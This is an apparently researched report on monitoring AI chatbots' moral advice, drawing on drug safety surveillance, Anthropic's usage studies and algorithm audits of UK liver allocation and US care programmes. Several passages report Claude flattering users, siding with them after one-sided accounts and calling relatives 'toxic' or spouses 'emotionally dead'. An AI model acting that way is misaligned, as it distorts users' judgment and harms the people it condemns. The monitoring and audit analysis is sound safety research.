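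Someone also has to categorize each complaint. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary for this, but nothing comparable exists for moral advice. Categories that are too narrow would split the 40 complaints among headings such as "called a relative abusive", "advised cutting contact" and "ignored the other side", and some headings might then have too few cases to show a pattern. In a category as broad as "bad advice", the 40 would be hard to notice among hundreds of complaints about recipes and tax returns.

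The developer has an interest in the outcome, so it should not be the only one to sort the complaints. Sorters should not know which version a complaint concerns, in case they expect the new one to be worse. An AI grader could sort most of the complaints, but replacing the grader could create a false pattern. If a new grader recognised twice as many cases as the old one and went into use on the day of a release, the new version would have a PRR of 2 even if nothing else had changed. To prevent this, staff would have to sort the old complaints again with the new grader.

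The results also depend on who reports. In the Yellow Card evaluation, only 10.6% of the pairs appeared in both patients' and professionals' reports. Patients' reports had a median of 45 words, compared with 15 for professionals', but a larger share of the professionals' signals concerned serious reactions. Users, therapists and estranged relatives would probably describe different harms too, so a database of users' reports alone would miss some patterns.

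### Which chatbots to compare

The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. Buciuman, Dobrea and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety*, compared reports of anxiety for ibuprofen and other painkillers. The odds ratio was 2.93 against ketoprofen and 2.45 against aspirin, which would suggest a problem with ibuprofen. But ibuprofen had proportionally fewer reports of anxiety than naproxen, celecoxib and two others.

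The same would happen if analysts compared a companion chatbot with a coding assistant. People rarely ask a coding assistant about their families, so nearly any companion would have a high ratio for complaints about family advice. The users also differ. People in the middle of a family crisis may prefer a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, and they are more likely to end up estranged whatever it tells them. Drug researchers have the same difficulty with diabetes drugs and pancreatitis, because diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis.

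Comparing only similar products reduces these problems but can hide a harm that the products share. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart, which may stand out against all other drugs but not against other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. Similarly, a flattering companion chatbot might look normal beside other flattering companions. The choice of comparison can matter a great deal in a small group of products. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug, methylphenidate, supplied 51% of the reports in the comparison group. Using it alone as the comparison amplified the other drugs' signals 4.8-fold.

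Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the whole database, then repeating the calculation with narrower comparison groups, each chosen in advance for a stated reason. For the new chatbot version, these could be complaints about the version it replaced, complaints about rival chatbots released at about the same time, and all complaints about personal advice. If the ratio stayed high against all three, differences in topic or users would be a less likely explanation.

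### What developers can add

AI developers do have a denominator, the number of conversations with each version, and they can use a grader to estimate how many of those conversations were about personal relationships.

In the invented example, if the new version had 10 million conversations about relationships and all the other versions together had 22.5 million, both groups would have four complaints per million such conversations. The PRR would be high because people used the new version for personal advice more than they used the others. But if the new version had only 2.5 million of these conversations, its rate would be 16 per million, four times that of the others, and the developer would have good reason to worry.

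A rate, unlike the PRR, can rise just because complaining has become easier. If the developer made its complaint button easier to find in the new version, complaints of every kind might double. The rate would double too, but the PRR would not change, because it depends only on the mix of complaints. Developers should therefore calculate both, and look for an explanation when the two lead to different conclusions.

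The developer can also rerun the conversations that led to complaints. But the new version had already failed in the conversations behind the 40 complaints, so these may be especially hard cases for it, and an older version could do better on them without being better overall. For a fairer comparison, the developer should also run both versions several times on the 90 conversations behind the other complaints.

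An outside body could not do any of this with the complaints alone. Researchers who use the FDA's database have a similar problem, because they can download the coded data but may need a freedom of information request to get the written accounts. A reporting scheme for AI could avoid this problem by requiring developers to supply monthly conversation counts for each version and broad topic, and to release transcripts, with users' consent, when a pattern justifies an investigation.

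## What records of real conversations show

A reporting scheme collects cases only from people who suspect that something went wrong. In active surveillance, investigators search records of use for harm, so they can find cases that nobody suspected.

The FDA's Sentinel is the best-known system of this kind for drugs, and it supplied the comparison of self-harm among people taking semaglutide and similar drugs. Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build such a system. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers. To answer a question, the FDA sends them all the same program, which they run before sending back the results, mostly as totals, so the agency can study millions of patients without collecting their files.

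Insurance records suit drug safety monitoring because they usually show both the exposure and the outcome. For example, they might show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug in March and a hospital admitted the patient in May. Chatbot records rarely contain the outcome, so studies of these records show much more about the advice people get than about how it affects them.

### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

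A company's staff could not read a million private conversations, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, that uses Claude to read the conversations instead. Unlike tests before release, which depend on knowing in advance what to look for, the tool can also find patterns that nobody expected.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the tool works. A researcher writes a question, such as whether the AI pushes back on the user at any point, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. If the question has a fixed set of answers, the tool counts how often each one occurs. If it is open-ended, the tool groups similar answers and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or users, and the researcher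 sees only the descriptions and the counts.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues used this approach to study how chatbots can distort users' beliefs, values and actions. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded the 93% that looked irrelevant, such as requests to fix computer code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 on several scales.

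The most relevant scale measures "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that the AI's moral judgments will replace the user's own. The examples in the table come from the grader's instructions, and the rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Rating | What the grader looks for | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps users work out what they value | Asked about a break-up, the AI asks what matters to the user in the relationship | About 98% |
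| Mild | The user occasionally asks for a verdict but keeps control | The user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the AI says yes | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for verdicts, or gets one very confident verdict on a major decision | The user asks again and again who is in the right in a dispute over a sister's wedding | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user treats the AI's values as more authoritative than their own | The user asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person | 1 in 2,100 |

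About 1 in 190 conversations (7,883) were moderate or severe. Roughly 700, or 1 in 2,100, were severe. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe ones.

The scale mainly measures how far users hand over their moral judgment, not whether the verdicts were right, fair or kind. Someone who asked forty times whether they were a good person, and got gentle reassurance each time, would count as severe. The brother case, with one verdict on one evening, would probably count as mild, or as moderate if the grader thought the verdict confident enough and the decision important enough. The same goes for the case of the woman whom a chatbot blamed for her mother's death in a care home, however cruel the wording.

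The grader is also instructed to ignore replies that mainly support a judgment the user has already expressed, unless the AI adds a confident moral verdict of its own about somebody else. The 1 in 2,100 figure therefore excludes much ordinary flattery.

The researchers had Claude describe the 7,883 conversations in 141 groups. Verdicts on somebody's character were the most common feature, followed by instructions about what to do. Nearly all the users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few argued with the answer. The moral conversations mostly did not escalate, with users returning for another verdict on the same situation, whereas in conversations that encouraged false beliefs, the beliefs usually became more elaborate as the conversation went on.

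One group of conversations closely resembles the brother case. In these, which ran from about 40 exchanges to more than 200, Claude called parents and other relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and assured users that they "don't owe them anything". Many users said they trusted its judgment, including one who wrote "you're better at the moral math". Many also made major decisions based on it, such as cutting off a relative. In another group, Claude described the spouses of people having affairs as "emotionally dead" and the affairs as "choosing authenticity". In other conversations, it called colleagues "vultures" and "cowards".

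These patterns were much more common in some topics than in others. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for distorting beliefs, values or actions. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking about their family, and it could fall just because more programmers signed up. A monitoring body should ask for separate rates for each topic.

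### Users liked the conversations that worried the researchers

Sharma and colleagues also applied their graders to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, values or actions. The pattern was similar across topics, so more generous ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones do not fully explain it.

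These ratings are imperfect evidence because only some users leave them, they apply to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. But Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference when they assigned flattering and critical answers at random, which makes the result more believable. A developer looking for bad moral advice should therefore draw a random sample of conversations on risky topics, regardless of their ratings.

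Users gave below-average ratings when they showed regret about a value judgment or an action, but users who had come to believe something false because of Claude still gave above-average ratings.

Ratings also matter because developers can train on them. Many developers build a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and use it to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgment about as often as answers picked at random, so the preference model neither favoured such answers, as users seemed to, nor discouraged them. The grader sometimes gave different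 marks to answers with no apparent difference, and this noise could have hidden a small effect.

The rated conversations are also the only ones that show a trend. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models may not be the cause, because the rise continued over several months instead of happening all at once. Different people may have begun to give ratings, or users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. A change in topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

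Anthropic could not check the trend in a random sample of all conversations, because it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. It could avoid this problem by running the same graders every month and keeping the counts after deleting the conversations.

### Why the search found no distorted values

The ratings so far measure the potential for distortion. For conversations rated moderate or severe, the graders also looked for signs that distortion had happened. They found false beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and regretted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found no case of Claude distorting a user's values.

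The definition explains much of this result. A transcript counted only if it showed that the user had adopted a moral view from Claude and later regretted or disowned it because of Claude's influence. Regret about how things turned out was not enough. This rule misses users who never recognized the influence or never came back to tell Claude about it, just as a drug regulator would miss liver injuries if it counted only those that patients reported to their pharmacy and blamed on the drug.

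By the rule of three, finding no cases among 7,883 flagged conversations means that the true rate of visible regret in such conversations is probably below 1 in 2,600. Claude is therefore unlikely to be often talking people into moral views that they reject before the conversation ends. But the calculation assumes that the grader would recognise a case, and the researchers never found a genuine one to test the grader on. Among the conversations that users had rated, the grader did flag some as cases of this kind, and those had poor ratings, but without a confirmed example it is hard to know how many of the flags were correct. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the zero count as evidence that no distortion occurred.

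A more sensitive grader would only partly help. The instructions rightly exclude genuine moral learning, in which a user thinks about what the AI said and reaches a new view that feels like their own. But a user whom the chatbot talked into a view may feel the same way at first. The difference may appear only after the user has lived with the decision for months, and someone would have to ask them about it then.

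### People who ask what they should do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers more ordinary conversations. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, or 37,657, people asked what they personally should do, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a relationship. Health accounted for 27% of these guidance conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%.

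A grader then checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, but relationship questions are much more common than spirituality questions and produced the most cases, about 1,100 in the sample, or a third of the total. One common pattern was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, as in the brother case.

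Users pushed back on Claude more often in conversations about relationships (21%) than in those about other subjects (15% on average). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. (These figures would average about 10%, which doesn't quite match the overall rate of 9%.) The pushback may have caused Claude to give way, or users may push back more in the kinds of quarrel where Claude already tends to flatter them.

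This study and the one by Sharma and colleagues would detect different failures. If a user calls their brother a monster and the chatbot warmly agrees, that is sycophancy, though the conversation might not count towards distorted values. The verdict in the care-home case might count towards distorted values, but it is clearly not flattery, and a grader that rewards frankness might even approve of it. A developer that tracked only sycophancy could reduce it by making its chatbot harsher, and its figures would show only improvement.

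Anthropic used these findings to change its next models. It identified ways that users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a flood of one-sided detail, and wrote artificial conversations about relationships that included them. In training, the model gave two answers to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed the company's published principles. Claude Opus 4.7 then had half the sycophancy rate of Claude Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and the rate fell in other areas too.

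The halved rate comes from a stress test, not everyday use. Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the feedback button. It gave the new model part of each one as if the model had written the earlier replies itself. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said, which makes this a hard test and the result encouraging. But the test measures how well the new model recovers from a bad start, and most users begin a new conversation.

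It is also unclear how much the new training data contributed. Many things change between one model and the next, and Anthropic did not train a version of Opus 4.7 without the relationship conversations for comparison. The test may also have favoured Opus 4.7 if some of the conversations were chosen because Opus 4.6 had failed in them. And because Claude graded the answers in both training and the test, the new model may partly have learned to give answers that Claude grades highly.

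Even so, this is the nearest thing in AI to a complete cycle of drug monitoring. A search of ordinary records turned up a problem, and the company then looked for the circumstances that made it worse, changed the product and tested the new version. The next step would be to repeat the original count on everyday conversations with Opus 4.7, using the same grader.

### How much a grader's mistakes matter

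All these figures depend on how accurately Claude rates conversations. Sharma and colleagues checked its ratings against those of one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

An error of one level matters most at the top of the scale, because moderate conversations outnumber severe ones by about ten to one. Suppose 7,100 conversations were truly moderate and the grader wrongly rated 5% of them severe. About 350 of the roughly 700 conversations rated severe would then be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out a 5% error rate, because even a perfect score would be compatible with a rate of 6%, by the rule of three.

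Other mistakes would make the published rates too low. When the researchers tested the small screening model on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those the full graders rated moderate or severe. One person's ratings also can't show how much people would disagree. In the British trial of AI advice, clinicians and counsellors often disagreed about which replies were harmful, and agreeing on moral verdicts is unlikely to be easier.

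A simple formula shows how such errors affect a rate:

observed rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Here t is the true share of sycophantic conversations, s is the share of those that the grader catches, and f is the share of the others that it flags by mistake. If the grader in the guidance study caught 90% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, the observed 9% would mean a true rate of 4.7%, and the observed 25% for relationships would mean a true rate of 23.5%. A small share of false alarms can nearly double a low rate while barely changing a high one, so the true contrast between relationships and other topics would be greater than the observed one.

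That holds only if the grader makes mistakes equally often in every topic. Conversations about relationships are more emotional, and the grader could mistake sympathy for flattery. If it wrongly flagged 15% of honest relationship conversations, the true rate there would be about 13%. Anthropic checked a small subset of the ratings by hand, using conversations that users had given it permission to read. To correct the rates, it would need to check each topic separately, with enough conversations to estimate both false positives and false negatives.

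The descriptions of groups need more caution than the counts. Anthropic warns in an appendix that Claude sometimes "assumes the worst" when it summarises conversations, partly because its instructions encourage it to describe harm clearly. It may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". If Claude must name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor.

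This warning applies more to the lurid details of the 7,883 conversations than to the rate of 1 in 2,100, which comes from a fixed scale that includes "none". Sharma and colleagues also followed the appendix's recommendation to select conversations with a separate grader before asking for descriptions. Still, a description of a group may fit its worst conversations better than its typical ones. The phrases about toxic parents and emotionally dead spouses show that such conversations happen, but not how many of the 7,883 were like that.

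### What the records leave out

Both studies examined conversations one at a time. If the user in the brother case had asked about him on five evenings, the sample would have included at most five mild conversations, and nobody would have seen that one person was coming to rely on the chatbot. Both studies also cover only the consumer version of Claude, so they omit products that other businesses build on the model, such as companion apps, and provide no direct evidence about other companies' chatbots.

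Protecting privacy also makes problems harder to detect. Because nobody can read the conversations behind a category, a badly worded question can produce misleading results without anyone noticing. The rule that drops small groups is a particular problem for safety monitoring. Suppose Claude gave cruel verdicts to bereaved carers once in every 100,000 conversations. A sample of 250,000 would contain two or three of these, probably too few for the tool to show. Doctors first suspected thalidomide because of small numbers of very unusual births, and this rule would remove evidence of that kind. Anthropic intends to raise the minimum group size substantially, which makes sense for privacy but would hide more rare harms. Finding them would depend on reports from users, who can agree to let someone read the conversation.

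The largest gap in these records is still what happened after the conversation. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional, but Anthropic points out that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. It suggests following up with users through Anthropic Interviewer, its system for research interviews, whose privacy terms already allow Anthropic to combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Interviews a few months later could show whether people followed the advice and whether they regretted it. They would not include people who declined to take part, or the brother, who would not have been invited.

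Another concern is that Anthropic held the data, supplied the grader and decided what to publish. It has published unflattering findings, including the 25% rate for relationships, and two of the four researchers on the December study came from outside the company. But readers can't know which analyses it ran and did not publish. A drug company's own safety study can be sound, yet regulators don't rely on the company alone to decide which questions to ask.

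### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. The company believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outside researchers. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

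The arrangement resembled Sentinel in that the researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them on its own computers, and only aggregated results came out. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work for users' privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not block a finding for being inconvenient. It edited or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly where they described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It then published the same aggregated data the researchers had received.

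Anthropic also hired specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. In two weeks they could not identify anyone, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular piece of open-source software.

The pilot was slow and expensive. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but a privacy review after each attempt would have made this impractical for outsiders, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations in which they could check the answers themselves. People use the chatbots in WildChat more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had distorted them.

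None of the three groups studied moral advice. Stanford came closest, finding that in more than half of conversations, users handed Claude tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Oxford looked at users' moods, and METR at how much time programmers save. A group interested in moral judgment could have used the same arrangement only if Anthropic had accepted it as a partner. Anthropic picked groups it already knew, which is reasonable for a pilot. In Sentinel, the FDA chooses the questions and drug makers have no veto.

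Some evaluators have since gained closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have employee-level access and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with METR and three other groups, each with an agreed scope. Both companies' arrangements mainly concern the dangers of the most capable models, and it is unclear whether they extend to users' conversations. Even if they do, employee-level access might add little, because Anthropic's employees see only aggregated results when they use the tool for research.

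The first results also show that what an outside reviewer can publish depends heavily on the terms of its agreement with the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this. Aggregated figures on family quarrels should be less commercially sensitive, and the August pilot suggests that a company can publish nearly all of them.

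A closer counterpart to Sentinel would send the same questions to every large chatbot company. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions partly to allow such comparisons. An independent body could ask each company to apply these instructions to a random sample of conversations every month and return the counts for each topic and model version. Each company would probably grade with its own model, and some models might be more lenient than others. To measure this, the body could give every grader the same few thousand conversations, shared with users' consent, and compare the results with ratings by several people who did not know which chatbot had given the advice.

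## Outcome audits of systems that decide who gets care or help

Records of chatbot conversations rarely show what happened to people afterward, but institutions that use systems to decide who gets care or help usually have that information. Investigators can therefore carry out an *outcome audit*, which compares how different groups fared under such a system. An audit can reveal harm even to people who never knew the system had scored them.

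### How Britain ranks patients for a liver

Before 2018, donor livers in Britain went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by urgency of need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, began offering livers from brain-dead donors mainly to named patients on a national list.

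For most of these patients, the order depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, the algorithm uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to predict how long each patient would live with that liver and how long without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference between the two predictions gets the first offer (Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*).

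One might expect this to favour the young, who have the most years to gain. But the calculation stops after five years, because longer follow-up data were not readily available when the developers built it:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with the liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 40 years with a liver transplant and three without, while a 62-year-old would live 15 years with a transplant and one without. The younger patient gains 37 years and the older one 14. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the older patient gets the liver.

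Researchers in Edinburgh measured the effect on 1,808 patients whose disease was severe enough to qualify for the waiting list. They used the patients' own ages and blood results, filled in the other inputs with representative made-up values, and then compared two age groups.

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
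| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the usual measure, yet the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by about 600 days. Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, because most patients of any age live for nearly all five years. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a score intended to measure benefit therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant.

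### Ten years from warning to review

The developers had tested the score before using it. Allen and colleagues simulated who would have received livers under different rules, using patient registrations that had not been used to build the models. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population.

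The first years of real use also looked encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10 to 11% in the three years before the scheme, 6% in the scheme's first year, 8% in its second, 12% in the first year of the pandemic and 8 to 9% afterwards. The early fall can't be attributed entirely to the score, because the move from regional lists to a national one happened at the same time.

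Totals like these don't show which patients gained and which lost. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned through official channels that a five-year limit would underestimate the benefit to younger people. The scheme started with the limit anyway, and a revision in 2022 kept it.

Individual patients had little chance of finding the pattern. Narayanan and colleagues describe how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not overrule it, and there was no appeals process. When she asked the health service for an explanation, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator, built by a surgeon and his team, that let her see how the score treated younger patients. Even a patient who knew about the score could have concluded little from a long wait,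 since livers are scarce and some blood groups are hard to match.

The *Financial Times* published Meredith's story in November 2023. In it, a liver specialist said nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and 285 through other routes. The reply refutes the claim that younger patients had no chance, but it doesn't show how many equally ill people of that age were waiting, or how many older patients in the same condition got a liver.

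TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. This comparison is weaker than the Edinburgh study's because it doesn't match patients by disease severity.

In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to reconsider the weight given to age and to count years of survival beyond the fifth (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). The agency was due to present draft recommendations on September 23, 2025, about ten years after the first warning (PSC Support, *NLOS*).

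Investigators found another fault in the score sooner. The algorithm predicted that patients with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. During roughly the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the calculation in October 2022. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) used the case to argue for transparency.

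The likely cause was that the developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using two different sets of records. Each model could look sensible on its own, so someone had to run the same patient through both to see the fault. A tester might similarly check a chatbot by describing the same quarrel twice, once with a brother and once with a sister.

### Predicted cost in place of need

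American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to choose whom to help. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, an audit of one of the most widely used of these systems. They had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

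The audit compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, their average illness at any given score would be the same:

average illness (Black patients with score R) = average illness (White patients with score R)

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

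The algorithm had been trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They do, but in the hospital's records Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including poverty, which can make it harder to get to a doctor, and distrust or discrimination in the clinic.

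The bias almost disappears when the tool is judged by cost instead of illness. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The tool could therefore pass the industry's usual test, which measures how well an algorithm predicts cost. The Society of Actuaries used this measure to evaluate the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. The developer had also left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the bias.

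Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each would place in the top 3%.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
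| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although each version predicted all the outcomes reasonably well. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice of what to predict mattered so much.

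The study's best-known figure is larger. In a simulation that removed the gap in illness, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measures the disparity but doesn't predict what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, and it replaced healthier White patients only with sicker Black ones. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

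Patients could hardly have reported any of this, because someone who isn't offered a nurse has no reason to suspect an algorithm, and many people didn't know such algorithms existed. Doctors saw the scores, but the bias was hard to see in individual patients' scores. Doctors also made the final decision about who joined the programme, but this corrected little of the bias, if any. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score would have produced 26.9%.

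The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. That result came from existing records, so the fix still needed to be tested in use.

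### Forms made for single events

A compulsory reporting system might not have found either problem. The FDA already has one for medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain harms and malfunctions, and the agency publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Researchers who examined the database's records on about 950 AI-enabled devices approved from 2010 to 2023 concluded that the system was inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe and effective.

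A report of this kind suits an infusion pump that stops working during an operation, because there is a device, a patient and a moment when something went wrong. But an algorithm that puts a patient fortieth on a list instead of tenth may be working exactly as its developer intended. There is also no single event to report when a system slowly becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed, or when it gives very different scores to two nearly identical people. A device with no reports could therefore be safe, or it could have failures that nobody can see in one patient.

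Combining evidence from several uses of the same system can reveal patterns that are too weak to detect in any one use. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, imagine a hospital that uses a language model to summarise hospital stays, draft appointment notes and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each, but too rarely to see a pattern. When the hospital analyses all three together, it finds that the errors happen when the model receives very long records. This approach could also work for moral judgments, since one model might rank applicants in several departments. However, unfair rankings are harder for staff to notice than missing information, because they look normal until someone compares groups.

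Britain's MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and its call for evidence drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. *How AI Can Assist With Postmarketing Changes* (Wood, 2026) reports that 61% to 68% of each group, including patients, clinicians and industry, thought the requirements for monitoring after release were insufficient.

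The groups agreed on this even though they disagreed about regulation in general, with 77% of patients and the public calling it too loose and 65% of industry respondents calling it too restrictive. However, people chose whether to respond, and their answers are opinions about the rules, not a count of failures.

In September 2026 an independent commission led by NHS doctors recommended continuous monitoring of AI medical devices throughout their working lives and a way for the public to search safety information about each device, including adverse incidents. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) says the government will respond later.

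More monitoring would not necessarily have exposed the problem with the liver score sooner, because NHS Blood and Transplant already tracked outcomes for each age group. In its ninety-month review, it tested whether the share of each group receiving a transplant within a year had changed over time, and found that it had for every group except patients aged 17 to 24. Those tests compared each group with its own past. The Edinburgh researchers asked whether patients of different ages with equally severe disease would get the same priority, which monitoring can show only if the plan includes that comparison.

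### What an audit needs

An auditor first needs outcomes that don't come from the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues would have found almost no bias if the hospital's bills had been their only data. They also needed diagnoses and laboratory results, and even these may have missed illness in people who seldom saw a doctor.

Outcomes are harder to interpret when the treatment changes them. Once a patient receives a liver, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it. If the sickest patients receive transplants first, those who stay on the list are healthier, and a model trained on their survival may be too optimistic about the sickest patients. Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar mistake in an older model, which predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them to intensive care.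 The developers noticed the mistake before anyone used the model. Otherwise, doctors might have withheld that care.

The auditor also has to know which group each patient belongs to, and the groups have to be large enough to compare. If the hospital in the American audit had deleted race from its records to avoid discrimination, the audit would have been impossible and the algorithm would have been no fairer. Group size can be a problem even in a national program. About 930 adults a year join the British list for a non-emergency liver transplant. Suppose a tenth of them belonged to a minority, and 50% of that minority received a liver within a year, compared with 60% of everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an auditor would need about 217 patients from the minority. Enrolling that many would take more than two years, and the auditor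 would have to wait another year to learn what happened to the last of them.

The records must also identify the version of the algorithm. NHS Blood and Transplant accidentally introduced an untested change to its liver scheme on September 11, 2019, while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes. The change altered how many patients appeared as named candidates, and the agency removed it eight days later. An auditor who didn't know about it would have mixed offers from those eight days with offers from the intended version.

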